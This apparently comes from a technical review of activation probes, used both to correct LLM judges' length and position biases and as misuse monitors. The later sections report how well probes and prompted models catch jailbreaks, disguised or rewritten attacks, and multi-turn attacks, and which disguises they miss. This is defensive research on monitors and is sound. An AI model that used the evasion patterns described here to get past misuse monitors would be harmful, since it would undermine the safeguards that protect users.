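Mukherjee and Sitaram tested 50 open-weight judges on the adversarial part of LLMBar, a benchmark of paired answers to an instruction. In this part, people judged the better-looking answer to be worse. Each judge compared every pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged the two results, which cancels a constant preference for one position. For example, if a judge gives answer A an 80% chance of being better when A comes first and 40% when it comes second, the average is 60%.

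On the adversarial part of the benchmark, the judges' verdicts, averaged over both answer orders, agreed with people on 45.6% of pairs, which is worse than chance. The same judges had a median accuracy of 89% on the easy part. When they saw each adversarial pair in only one order, agreement was slightly higher, at 48.3%, because position bias partly masked their bias towards long answers.

Mukherjee and Sitaram then trained two kinds of probe on the same activations. One uses the early version of the verdict at each layer (described in the section on costs), and the other uses a compressed activation. The early-verdict probe matched people's judgments on 75.8% of pairs, and the activation probe matched them on 84.6%.

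A probe could score well here by learning to prefer short answers, since always choosing the shorter answer scores 79.9%. When the researchers removed the linear effect of length and eight other surface features, the activation probe still scored 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for shuffled labels. Removing these effects cut the probe's lead over the verdict from 39 points to about 23. On a subset of pairs with balanced lengths, a probe scored 68.4% and the averaged verdict 48.2%. Some of the remaining lead could still come from unmeasured surface features.

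Probes helped weak judges most. Over eight benchmarks, they raised the accuracy of the weakest quarter of judges from 0.50 to 0.65 and narrowed the gap to the strongest quarter from 0.17 to 0.08. Adding probes also changed which judge was best on seven of the eight benchmarks, so a company that plans to add a probe should compare its candidate judges with their probes attached.

### The surface-confound score

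LLMBar is an extreme case. To predict where a probe would help, Mukherjee and Sitaram used a surface-confound score, which is the cross-validated accuracy of a classifier that uses only the lengths of the two answers. Suppose the support company's staff compare 500 pairs of draft replies and choose the shorter one in 400. The classifier learns to pick the shorter reply and scores 0.80. If staff choose the shorter reply in 250 pairs, length doesn't help and the score is about 0.50. Computing the score requires some labelled pairs but no activations.

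The next table gives average accuracies over the 50 judges, with the benchmarks in order of this score:

| Benchmark | Surface-confound score | Verdict, one order | Verdict, both orders | Early-verdict probe | Activation probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.96 | 0.620 | 0.684 | 0.840 | 0.907 |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 0.80 | 0.483 | 0.456 | 0.758 | 0.846 |
| RewardBench, easy | 0.77 | 0.690 | 0.815 | 0.868 | 0.879 |
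| MT-Bench | 0.62 | 0.626 | 0.697 | 0.739 | 0.756 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.59 | 0.566 | 0.616 | 0.623 | 0.631 |
| JudgeBench | 0.52 | 0.516 | 0.545 | 0.540 | 0.548 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (safety) | 0.51 | 0.564 | 0.608 | 0.622 | 0.647 |
| HH-RLHF (helpful and harmless) | 0.49 | 0.551 | 0.582 | 0.563 | 0.555 |

The early-verdict probe's gain over the single-order verdict follows the score closely. To measure this, one ranks the benchmarks from 1 to 8 by score and again by gain, and takes the difference d between the two ranks for each benchmark. The squared differences sum to 8, so the rank correlation is

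ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 8) / (8 × 63) = 0.90

It stayed between 0.86 and 0.96 when the researchers left out any one benchmark, and scores from one run predicted the gains in a second run at 0.95. They suggest using a probe when the score is about 0.75 or higher, and rechecking that threshold on new kinds of data.

The gain over the single-order verdict overstates the probe's usefulness, because asking the judge in both orders and averaging the verdicts needs no labels. Compared with this averaged verdict, the early-verdict probe gained 0.30 on LLMBar, 0.16 on RewardBench 2 and at most 0.05 on four other benchmarks, and lost slightly on JudgeBench and HH-RLHF. In a smaller test with 256 labels, the probe was 17 to 21 points more accurate on the two most confounded benchmarks than fixes that don't use the activations: averaging the orders, taking a majority vote of five verdicts,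 or telling the judge to ignore length and position. On JudgeBench and Chatbot Arena, it was level with these fixes or up to 5 points worse.

Part of the correlation would also appear if probes learned only length, because such a probe does well where length predicts the label, so its gain will tend to rise with the score. On RewardBench 2, the length-only classifier beat both probes, and removing the surface features left a probe only 0.086 above the shuffled-label control. That test can't show whether probes learn more than length, because length and quality are so closely tied there that removing one removes most of the other. The controls on LLMBar are better evidence that probes recover something besides length.

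The score describes only the labels, so it can be high even when the judge's verdicts are already right. This would happen if the company's staff and its judge both preferred short replies. RewardBench's easy part may be an example, since its score is 0.77 and averaging the two orders already gives an accuracy of 0.815.

Mukherjee and Sitaram predicted that a probe would not help when a judge scores a single answer against a rubric, because there is no second answer whose length or position could mislead the judge. They tested this on two benchmarks of answers in Indian languages, each with 80 human scores. The average correlations with the human scores were −0.006 and 0.013 for the judges' own scores, and 0.017 and −0.053 for the probes' scores.

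The prediction held, but the test is weak. A judge whose scores don't correlate with people's may be unable to grade these answers, in which case a probe would have nothing to recover. Eighty labels are also few for training a probe. Mukherjee and Sitaram point to earlier work by Lai and colleagues, in which combining the scores from several layers did improve a judge's ratings of single answers.

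### Probes and fine-tuned judges with the same labels

Mukherjee and Sitaram compared probes with fine-tuning twice, and the results point in opposite directions. In the smaller comparison, they gave each method the same 256 human labels and averaged over four judges:

| Benchmark | Verdict | Early-verdict probe | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, adversarial | 0.437 | 0.774 | 0.881 |
| JudgeBench | 0.547 | 0.537 | 0.537 |
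| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.667 | 0.592 | 0.753 |
| Average | 0.550 | 0.634 | 0.724 |

LoRA had the best average result and was never worse than the probe. The probe achieved three quarters of LoRA's gain on LLMBar but made the judge worse on the safety comparisons. A probe on compressed activations was not tested here, but it might have done better, since it beat the early-verdict probe on seven of the eight benchmarks above.

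In the larger comparison, they fine-tuned all the weights of Mistral-Small-24B on 3,349 labels and fitted an early-verdict probe to the unchanged model with the same labels:

| Benchmark | Test pairs | Original judge | Full fine-tuning | Early-verdict probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 225 | 0.787 | 0.818 | 0.893 |
| LLMBar | 47 | 0.51 | 0.660 | 0.660 |
| JudgeBench | 93 | 0.548 | 0.495 | 0.570 |
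| PKU-SafeRLHF | 225 | 0.716 | 0.569 | 0.707 |
| All | 590 | 0.700 | 0.659 | 0.753 |

The probe's lead of about 5 points over the original judge is statistically reliable (confidence interval 1.7 to 8.3 points). But 24 of the 31 additional pairs it got right came from RewardBench 2, where length alone predicts the label almost perfectly.

The fine-tuned judge got 24 fewer pairs right than the original, losing 33 on safety and gaining 9 on everything else. The pool of labels appears to have included safety comparisons, so the judge got worse at something it was trained on, which suggests unsuitable training settings more than forgetting. In other judges, LoRA with 256 labels raised safety accuracy by almost 9 points, which supports the same explanation. Mukherjee and Sitaram did not tune the training recipe and acknowledge that doing so might have avoided the loss.

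LoRA with a workable recipe beat the probe, while full fine-tuning with a bad recipe did worse than the untrained judge. This difference in training is a better explanation of the two results than the number of labels, so they are not evidence that fine-tuning wins with few labels and loses with many.

Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, also found that probes beat fine-tuned judges. Their probe reads a pair of prompts that differ only in the last token. Each prompt shows the two answers and ends with a statement that the better one is Choice 1 or Choice 2. Let φ⁺ and φ⁻ be the activations at that last token in the two prompts, and μ⁺ and μ⁻ their averages over the dataset. The probe is

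d = (φ⁺ − μ⁺) − (φ⁻ − μ⁻), P(Choice 1 is better) = σ(w · d)

Subtracting one activation from the other removes what the prompts share, such as the topic. Subtracting the averages removes the general difference between the tokens "1" and "2". Suppose the activations for one comparison are (3, 5) and (1, 5), and the averages are (2.5, 5) and (1.5, 5). The activations differ by (2, 0) and the averages differ by (1, 0), so d = (2, 0) - (1, 0) = (1, 0).

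The probe also has a version without labels, which uses the direction in which the differences d vary most. It works if the largest remaining difference between the prompts is whether the model's other information supports the statement. The sign of this direction is arbitrary, so someone still has to determine which end means "better".

Probes, LoRA and full fine-tuning were each trained on 5,000 examples, using Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. In three datasets, the task was to judge which of two summaries or stories was better in some respect, such as coherence. Three others tested common sense. Probes trained with labels beat both kinds of fine-tuning on both groups of tasks at every model size. Fine-tuning was fairly competitive on common sense but did poorly on text quality, where even probes trained without labels did much better.

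Maiya and colleagues attribute this to the subjectivity of text quality. A probe has few weights, so human labels can quickly align it with the raters' taste, whereas fine-tuning adjusts far more weights and may need many more labels. They expect fine-tuning to overtake probes once there are enough labels. This may be right, but it does not explain why LoRA won with 256 labels in Mukherjee and Sitaram's test. The training recipe may also be a cause. Maiya and colleagues trained each model for one pass through the data and report no search for better settings.

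### Rating the novelty of research ideas

Schopf and colleagues compared a probe with LoRA on ratings instead of pairs. Their benchmark has 1,381 machine-learning research ideas, each with a list of related work and an expert's rating of its novelty from 1 to 5. Six commercial models mostly gave ratings in the middle of the scale, even when their written reasons resembled the experts'.

The method, Think-Probe-Respond, has a model reason about an idea using only verbal descriptions of the five rating levels. It stops the model at the last token of the reasoning, where a linear probe predicts the rating from the last layer's activation. The method then adds the matching description to the text, and the model writes a justification for it.

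The probe method, Think-Probe-Respond, beat LoRA and every prompting method on all nine open-weight models tested. Its macro-F1 was on average 22.3% higher than that of the best alternative for each model. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the five ratings, and each F1 score combines the share of predictions that were correct with the share of cases found. Think-Probe-Respond scored between 20.0 and 25.2 out of 100, so the 22.3% lead is only about 4 points.

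These scores are barely better than guessing. If someone picks each rating at random equally often, a rating that experts give to a share p of the ideas has an F1 of about

2 × p × 0.2 / (p + 0.2)

Random guessing scores at most 20, when the five ratings are equally common. The commercial models scored below this maximum, at 15 to 17, because they avoided the extreme ratings. The probe's ratings differed from the experts' by 1.0 to 1.1 levels on average, similar to LoRA (1.0 to 1.2) and prompting (0.9 to 1.1).

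The choice of which token the probe reads may also have raised its score. Schopf and colleagues justify reading the last reasoning token by comparing ten positions on the test set, and they don't mention any validation data. The last token averages 22.3 over the nine models, compared with 20.0 for the first reasoning token and 19.0 for a token three quarters of the way through the reasoning. Using one position for all nine models limits the inflation, and the end of the reasoning is a natural position to choose. Still, the probe would lose more than half of its lead if it read the first token. The result is some evidence that a probe spreads its ratings over the scale better than an untuned LoRA model does, but neither is accurate enough for the company to rely on.

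### Learning a stronger judge's scores

Human ratings are expensive, so a company might train a small model to imitate a large judge. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, did this by training probes on models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, graded solutions to mathematics and science problems from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including logic, fluency and factual accuracy. The probes learned to predict those grades from the small models' activations, mostly with fewer than 100 examples of each grade.

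The probes had F1 scores of 80 to 90% for telling good solutions (graded 4 or 5) from the rest, and scored about 50 to 60% for predicting the exact grade. Guessing the exact grade would score about 20%, because the researchers had balanced the grades. Asking the same small models for a grade usually scored more than 20 points lower than the probes. The probes also worked well as filters, since a student model trained on the solutions they ranked highest did about as well as one trained on DeepSeek-V3's own selection.

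Li and colleagues also fine-tuned a 0.6-billion-parameter model and RoBERTa on the grades, and they say the probes outperformed these too. Each task had at most a few hundred training examples, which favours the method with fewer weights to fit. They did not check the grades against human judgements, so the probes may share DeepSeek-V3's biases. The support company could use a probe as a cheap first filter before staff look at the replies that pass.

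### Transfer to other comparisons

Mukherjee and Sitaram's probes did not transfer well between benchmarks. A probe trained on LLMBar lowered accuracy by 0.29 on RewardBench 2. In tests that left out one benchmark at a time, an unadapted probe beat the judge's verdict on only one of the eight benchmarks. Training on several pooled datasets produced a probe that worked on a new dataset, but the gain was only 0.03. Much of the failure could come from probes learning a rule such as "the shorter answer wins", which helps on LLMBar but may be wrong elsewhere.

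Moving a probe to another judge worked slightly better. On LLMBar, a probe trained on 49 judges and applied to the fiftieth, without any of that judge's labels, beat the judge's own verdict by 0.08 on average. On JudgeBench and RewardBench 2, the probe did slightly worse than the judge's verdict.

Maiya and colleagues had more success transferring probes between datasets. They trained probes on Llama 3.1 70B with each of their six datasets and tested them on the other five. Over the 30 combinations, the probes trained with labels averaged an F1 of 0.73, and those trained without labels averaged 0.83. The probes trained without labels scored almost the same on a given test set whichever dataset they were trained on, because most of them had nearly the same direction. The directions of the probes trained with labels were mostly unrelated.

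The labelled probes' performance on other data depended heavily on which dataset they were trained on. Those trained on ROCStories or MCTACO, two of the common-sense datasets, averaged about 0.80, whereas one trained on ratings of news summaries (SummEval) averaged 0.66. Training on human labels can therefore fit a probe too closely to one dataset, which raises its score there and lowers it elsewhere.

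Several differences between the studies could explain why transfer worked for one and not the other. Maiya and colleagues used differences between matched prompts, and their datasets were not designed so that the worse answer looked better, except in one test where they trained probes on ordinary LLMBar pairs and tested them on the adversarial ones. The probes lost accuracy in that test, but they lost less than prompting did on every adversarial subset except one.

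Neither paper tested fine-tuned judges on benchmarks outside their training data, so the poor transfer of some probes is not evidence that a fine-tuned judge would transfer better. The support company should expect to label pairs of its own replies for either method.

### Estimating how likely a verdict is to be right

A probe can also estimate whether a judge's verdict is correct without changing it. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, trained linear probes to do this for judges that reason before choosing between two answers. The probe takes the activation at the last token as input and is trained to predict whether the verdict matches the label. Training minimises the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted chance that the verdict is right and y is 1 if it is right and 0 if not. The prompt also asks the judge to express its uncertainty before giving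 the verdict, so the activation can reflect that statement.

The training pairs came from a collection of about 23,000, part of them with a correct answer and part with only a human preference. JudgeBench and RewardBench served as unfamiliar data. Averaged over six judges of 8 to 70 billion parameters, the calibration errors were:

| Dataset | Confidence the judge states | Agreement among ten samples | Probe |
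|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with a correct answer (familiar) | 13.4% | 16.5% | 4.2% |
| Human preferences (familiar) | 16.4% | 16.8% | 6.6% |
| JudgeBench (unfamiliar) | 16.2% | 19.0% | 8.5% |
| RewardBench (unfamiliar) | 4.0% | 8.2% | 12.9% |

The probe was better calibrated than the judge's stated confidence for all six judges on JudgeBench, but worse calibrated for all six on RewardBench. Radharapu and colleagues attribute this to dataset difficulty. Judges are right more often on RewardBench, so their usual high confidence is closer to their actual accuracy, while the probe's lower confidence underestimates it.

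The support company could correct this by rescaling the probe's scores with a few hundred labels from the new data. Without those labels, it should not treat a score of 70% as a 70% probability.

Three of the six judges were fine-tuned to give better verdicts, and the probes worked on them as well as on the other three. The support company could also fine-tune its judge to make better choices, then fit a probe to find the ones staff should check. The study did not compare the probes with training a judge to state its confidence more accurately, so it can't show which gives better estimates.

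### Why the winner varies

A judge can choose the wrong answer for at least two reasons. Its activations may distinguish good answers from bad ones, but later layers give too much weight to length or position. Or its activations may not distinguish them, which is the problem of missing features again. A probe can correct the first kind of error with few labels, but the second requires training the judge.

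The support company's judge model might favour replies with a long apology. If the model's activations already reflect whether a reply solves the problem, a probe trained on a few hundred pairs may be enough. If staff prefer replies that follow the company's refund policy, and that policy was not in the model's training data, fine-tuning is more likely to help. The company could also put the policy in the prompt, which would need no training.

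In the 256-label comparison, a probe on the frozen judge achieved most of LoRA's gain on LLMBar, but only LoRA improved the judge on the safety comparisons. Neither method helped on JudgeBench, where choosing the right answer can require solving a hard math or coding problem. A few hundred labels are unlikely to teach a judge to do that, so the company would need a stronger judge.

Mukherjee and Sitaram also edited activations in 41 of the judges as they ran, to see where verdicts form. Replacing an activation with one from a run with the same two answers in the opposite order could reverse the verdict, starting at a median of 58% of the way through the network. The final verdict could not be read without a trained probe until about 91% of the way through. Removing the direction that represents length eliminated the length bias but did not improve agreement with people. So removing a bias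 does not always correct a judge's errors, and reading the better signal still requires a trained probe.

A successful probe does not show that the judge had reached the right conclusion and failed to report it. When Maiya and colleagues removed the probe's direction from the activations at every layer, the F1 score of the model's own verdicts changed by at most 0.03. The model apparently did not rely on that direction to reach its verdicts, though this doesn't make the probe less useful.

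Fine-tuning can outperform a probe even when the judge's output is at fault, because it can correct the output as well as the features. On LLMBar, the benchmark that suits probes best, LoRA beat the probe by almost 11 points. The probe's advantage there is that it gets most of the gain without changing the judge.

To find out which case she has, the engineer can label 500 pairs of replies and set aside 150 for testing. On the other 350, she can compute the length-only score, fit a probe and train a LoRA judge with a few learning rates, then compare the probe and LoRA with the verdict averaged over the two orders. If the probe and LoRA beat the verdict by similar amounts, the probe is the simpler choice. If only LoRA beats it, she should try a probe on the full activations before concluding that the information is missing, because the probe that lost to LoRA on safety used only one number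 per layer. With 150 test pairs, an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so she should treat a gap of two or three points as a tie.

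## Flagging harmful or high-stakes conversations

A misuse monitor has to check every conversation, unlike a judge, which grades only the answers it is given. Any conversation could include a request for help with a weapon or a cyberattack, though nearly all are harmless. A probe suits this job because it reuses the assistant's activations and so adds almost no computation to each conversation.

In published tests, good probes detect harmful or high-stakes conversations about as well as monitors built from small and medium-sized language models. Larger models that are fine-tuned or prompted for the task usually do better. Anthropic's production system combines a probe with a fine-tuned classifier.

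### False alarms when harmful conversations are rare

Suppose a provider handles a million conversations and one in 10,000 is harmful, which makes 100 harmful conversations and 999,900 harmless ones. If a share π of conversations is harmful, and the monitor flags a share t of the harmful ones and a share f of the harmless ones, the share of flags that are correct is

πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

For this provider, the results are:

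| Share of harmful conversations caught (t) | Share of harmless ones flagged (f) | Harmful conversations caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10% | 70 | 99,990 | 0.07% |
| 90% | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

The first row has the same error rates as the detector that found 70 of the support company's 100 wrong answers. That detector was useful to the company because it raised only 90 false alarms while finding them. Here it would raise about 1,400 false alarms for every harmful conversation it found.

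The false-alarm rate therefore matters far more than the share of harmful conversations caught. In the second row, catching all 100 harmful conversations instead of 90 would raise the share of correct flags only from 0.9% to 1%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth while still catching 90 would raise it to 8.3%.

AUROC is a poor measure of how many harmful conversations a monitor catches at a low false-alarm rate, because it averages over all false-alarm rates. If the scores of harmful and harmless conversations form two bell curves of equal width, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.92 catches 76% of harmful conversations at a 10% false-alarm rate, 37% at 1%, and 13% at 0.1%.

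Low false-alarm rates are also hard to measure. At a rate of 0.01%, a test with 10,000 harmless conversations would produce about one false alarm, so the estimate would depend mostly on luck. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging performance over false-alarm rates from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale, which gives the range from 0.1% to 1% as much weight as the range from 1% to 10%. In an ordinary AUROC, the range from 0.1% to 1% gets less than a hundredth of the weight.

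### Why a large model's features helped

Cunningham and colleagues used this measure to compare probes, partly retrained classifiers and separate fine-tuned classifiers on recognising requests for help with biological weapons. All the trained classifiers learned from about 70,000 prompts, half of them harmful. Claude 3.5 models wrote the prompts according to a list of permitted and forbidden content, and the researchers altered them by, for example, translating them, encrypting them or inserting them into known jailbreak templates.

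About 4,000 of the harmful test prompts were dangerous questions altered in similar ways, some of them absent from the classifiers' training data. The other 2,500 came from people who had tried to get past other classifiers and had obtained a harmful reply. The harmless test prompts included many that look harmful, so false-alarm rates would probably be lower on ordinary traffic.

The mean probe did worse than the smallest separate classifier, which costs 0.6% as much to run as the main model. The moving-average and suffix probes did about equally well, placing between the classifiers that cost 2% and 9% as much as the main model. Retraining a single layer of the main model gave results similar to those of the classifier that costs 25% as much. Retraining more layers brought no clear gain, and all the retrained versions did slightly worse than the fully trained classifier as large as the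 main model.

This advantage did not appear in the validation loss, where the partly retrained classifiers did no better than much smaller models. The researchers computed this loss on the last 100 batches of the synthetic training data, so it measures how well a classifier fits that kind of prompt and is of little use for predicting how it will do on unfamiliar ones.

A small, fully trained model can fit the synthetic prompts closely by adapting all its layers, but some of what it learns may be specific to those prompts, such as the look of a particular cipher. The large model learned its earlier layers from much broader data, and retraining only the last layer leaves them unchanged. If those layers already represent the meaning of a disguised question, the retrained layer can apply the same rule to a new disguise. This probably explains why the large model's features generalised better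 than expected from the validation loss, although the researchers did not test this explanation directly.

Another, simpler cause may be that validation loss penalises a classifier for being unsure even if it scores every harmful prompt above every harmless one, while the test measure depends only on the order of the scores. A classifier with one trained layer could be less confident than a fully trained one and still rank the prompts equally well.

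The large model's features alone were not enough for good performance. The mean probe used the same model as the other two probes but came last, probably because averaging dilutes short dangerous passages. The comparison may be slightly unfair to the small classifiers because the researchers trained each one on an amount of data proportional to its size. They note that longer training, or training on a larger model's outputs, could have improved the small classifiers.

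### From synthetic training data to real conversations

McKenzie and colleagues tested a larger change in the data, from short synthetic texts to real conversations and documents. Their monitors flag high-stakes situations, in which an assistant's answer could lead to serious harm. These include requests for medical or financial advice as well as misuse.

GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 training texts in English, French, German and Hindi. When the researchers first asked it directly for high-stakes and low-stakes examples, certain words made the two kinds too easy to tell apart. They therefore had GPT-4o invent pairs of situations and then write a message for each, and they removed texts dominated by words such as "minor". Even then, a classifier using only word counts was 88.9% accurate on the training data. On the test data, however, the probe far outperformed a classifier based on word statistics,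 so it had learned more than vocabulary.

The main probe was an attention probe on Llama-3.3-70B, with an average AUROC of 0.916 over six test sets. The next table compares it with prompted and fine-tuned monitors on each set. The label agreement is between GPT-4o, which labelled the data, and human reviewers, who checked 20 items per set.

| Test set | Content | Test items | Label agreement | Probe compared with the monitors |
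|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | Chats that include harmful requests | 2,984 | 89% | Roughly level overall, but behind the best prompted monitor |
| ToolACE | Synthetic conversations in which a model uses tools | 734 | 87% | Roughly level |
| MT Samples | Doctors' reports | 604 | 93% | Roughly level |
| MTS Dialog | Conversations between doctors and patients | 86 | 84% | Roughly level |
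| Mental Health | Social media posts | 540 | 92% | Worse than all or nearly all of them |
| Aya Redteaming | Prompts meant to elicit harmful replies | 1,513 | 75% | Better than all except the prompted 70-billion-parameter model |

The last two sets are the best test of how the methods generalise, because McKenzie and colleagues used no data from them during development. The probe did unusually well on Aya Redteaming and unusually badly on Mental Health. Its success on Aya Redteaming may partly reflect the labels. Reviewers often disagreed about which prompts were high-stakes, and the only other monitor that did well was also based on Llama-3.3-70B, which may classify prompts as high-stakes in much the same way as GPT-4o. The researchers could not explain the poor result on Mental Health, where the probe was also badly calibrated.

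Across all six datasets, the probe had a higher average AUROC than every 1-billion-parameter monitor and a fine-tuned 12-billion-parameter monitor. A fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model did better than the probe, as did prompted models with 27 and 70 billion parameters. The exact gaps are uncertain because the paper gives two averages for some monitors. It gives 0.929 and 0.970 for the prompted 70-billion-parameter model, and 0.877 and 0.916 for the prompted 8-billion-parameter model. The probe was therefore either ahead of the prompted 8-billion-parameter model or level with it.

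The fine-tuned 12-billion-parameter model surprisingly did worse than the 8-billion-parameter one, possibly because of poor settings. Combining 4 small batches in each update instead of 128 raised the larger model's AUROC on ToolACE development data from below 0.7 to about 0.9. Because one setting made such a large difference, it is hard to say how well fine-tuning could have done.

Probes on smaller models were nearly as good. The average AUROC was 0.913 for a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model and 0.887 on an 8-billion-parameter model. An operator therefore doesn't need a very large assistant to get a useful probe, at least for this concept.

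The results were weaker at a low false-alarm rate. When 1% of low-stakes items raised a false alarm, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes items and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. At these rates, the probe would find 43 of the 100 harmful conversations in the earlier example of a million, and the language-model monitor would find 55. Each would also raise about 10,000 false alarms. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that probes and most of the other monitors could not work alone where a false alarm directly affects a user.

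Even these figures may be optimistic, because the researchers removed items that GPT-4o rated as ambiguous, and a deployed monitor has to score those too. The MTS Dialog set also has only 43 low-stakes items, so a single false alarm puts its false-positive rate above 2%.

### Adding a few examples from the target data

Further training on examples from the settings where the monitor will be used made the probe much better. McKenzie and colleagues started with the probe trained on synthetic texts and trained it further on equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes examples from the four datasets that had development data. As few as 32 examples gave a clear improvement, and with more the probe outperformed the prompted 70-billion-parameter model.

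A probe trained on both synthetic texts and target examples beat one trained only on target examples, even with 256 target examples. The advantage was largest when target examples were scarce. Training on the synthetic texts first and the target examples second worked slightly better than mixing the two.

The support company's engineer could therefore generate a few thousand synthetic conversations, train a probe on them, and then ask staff to label a few dozen real ones. Finding harmful ones would be the hard part. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of 10,000 would contain about one, so staff would have to look among the conversations the first probe scored highest. This could miss kinds of harm that the first probe doesn't recognise, so they should also use user reports and other sources.

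The fine-tuned monitors did not get these target examples, so the gain doesn't show that probes adapt better. In a separate test that varied the amount of synthetic data, the probes learned from fewer examples than the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model. The mean probe was the best design for the smallest training sets, while the attention probe needed more data.

Hand-written test prompts showed what further training data should cover. The probe flagged a harmless story about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit, but stopped flagging it once the researchers removed the word "emergency". Humour could lower the score of a high-stakes message, as could placing a harmful request after a harmless one about holiday plans. An engineer could add pairs of training examples like these, in which the wording sounds too alarming or too mild for the actual stakes.

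### Longer prompts, conversations and disguised attacks

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* studies several other shifts. Its probes read Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations to detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. This is difficult because security staff and students have legitimate reasons to ask similar questions, such as how a past breach happened or whether a piece of code has weaknesses.

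The training data contained short prompts and multi-turn conversations, but no very long prompts or known jailbreaks. The test data contained all four, and many of the long prompts were close to a million tokens. The team also had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite attacks as stories that hide the request. For comparison, the team prompted three Gemini models to classify the same texts.

Two of the probes in the next table are designed for long inputs. The rolling-window probe computes an attention-weighted average for every run of 10 tokens and keeps the highest average. The team found the automated design through a search with a language model. The last column is a weighted error in which false alarms on ordinary traffic count most. All figures are percentages.

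| Classifier | Ordinary coding prompts flagged | Very long harmless prompts flagged | Very long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 8.7 | 20.7 | 2.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 0.2 | 0.2 | 13.4 | 20.9 | 10.6 | 33.9 | 2.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 0.7 | 0.2 | 55.4 | 27.4 | 10.6 | 41.8 | 3.71 |
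| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 3.3 | 35.5 | 2.38 |
| Automated design | 0.1 | 1.7 | 4.8 | 32.1 | 11.3 | 27.6 | 2.53 |
| Rolling-window probe | 0.7 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 2.4 | 42.5 | 2.64 |
| Attention probe | 0.3 | 0.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 2.4 | 43.4 | 3.53 |
| Linear mean probe | 1.1 | 0.5 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 70.5 | 47.6 | 6.18 |
| Linear moving-average probe | 1.0 | 13.6 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 3.0 | 14.2 | 8.63 |

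The rolling-window probe and the automated design both worked well on very long prompts without being trained on any. Among these prompts, they missed 3% to 5% of the attacks and flagged 1% to 2% of the harmless ones. An attention probe trained on long prompts did about as well but cost far more to train.

The moving-average probe has the lowest miss rates for multi-turn and rewritten attacks, but it raises too many false alarms to be a good monitor. It flagged 13.6% of very long harmless prompts and 75% of harmless conversations about security, probably because it is sensitive to stray tokens. Cunningham and colleagues found the same type of probe much more useful, but on a different task and without such long prompts.

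Prompted language models still outperformed probes on attacks that develop over several turns. Flash missed 13.5% of these attacks and Pro missed 20.9%, compared with 26% to 32% for the rolling-window, automated and long-trained probes. Those probes had been trained on multi-turn conversations, so including the format in the training data was not enough to match the prompted models. Recognising such an attack may require connecting requests that are harmless individually, with no single suspicious passage for a probe to detect.

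Flash was also the best of the language models on rewritten attacks, and it beat all three of those probes. But the rolling-window and long-trained attention probes missed only 2% to 3% of known jailbreaks, while the language models missed 9% to 11%. The same two probes raised false alarms on 11% and 5% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, compared with 13% to 20% for the language models.

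The paper claims that one version of the rolling-window probe outperformed every language model, but in its results that version scored 2.50, worse than Flash at 2.04 and Pro at 2.21 (lower is better). The uncertainty ranges are wide, so the paper's other description, "comparable", is fairer. The evidence that the new designs beat older probes is stronger. When the team resampled its 100 training runs per design, the rolling-window probe and the automated design had lower errors than both linear probes every time. The resampling did not show which of the two new designs was better.

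The weighted error also obscures a difference in false alarms, which matters when attacks are rare. On short prompts, the rolling-window probe and the automated design each missed about 9% to 10% of attacks, but the first flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts and the second 0.1%. With 100 attacks in a million such prompts, each would catch about 90 attacks, but the first would raise about 7,000 false alarms and the second about 1,000.

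The team only prompted its language models, so this study doesn't show how fine-tuned classifiers would have compared. The team also tried eight other prompts, but found no significant improvement. Fine-tuning Flash on the same attacks might have reduced its false alarms on legitimate security questions, where it had the most room to improve.

### Spending more computation on harder prompts

Most prompts are easy to classify, so a monitor can save effort by stopping early on those. Oldfield and colleagues did this within a single probe by adding their higher-degree terms to the linear score only when needed. The score after degree n is

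s_n = s_(n−1) + Σ λ_r (u_r · z)^n

where z is the average activation of the prompt, and training sets the 64 vectors u_r and the constants λ_r for each degree. The monitor stops as soon as σ(s_n) is close enough to 0 or 1.

Suppose the monitor stops when the probability of harm is below 0.1 or above 0.9. A recipe request with a linear score of −4 has a probability of 0.02, so the monitor stops after the linear term. A more ambiguous prompt has a linear score of 0.4, or a probability of 0.60, so the monitor goes on to the second-degree term. This adds 2.1 to the score and raises the probability to 0.92, so the monitor stops and flags the prompt.

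Oldfield and colleagues trained each degree in turn while keeping the earlier ones fixed. Without this, stopping early gave unreliable results, because training had only ensured that the complete sum worked. They used WildGuardMix, which has about 87,000 training prompts and 1,700 test prompts, many of them written to get around safety measures. The F1 scores on the test prompts were:

| Model | Linear probe | Neural probe | Fifth-degree probe |
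|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 88.0 | 88.5 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 85.5 | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.7 | 87.9 | 88.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83.2 | 83.8 | 84.5 |

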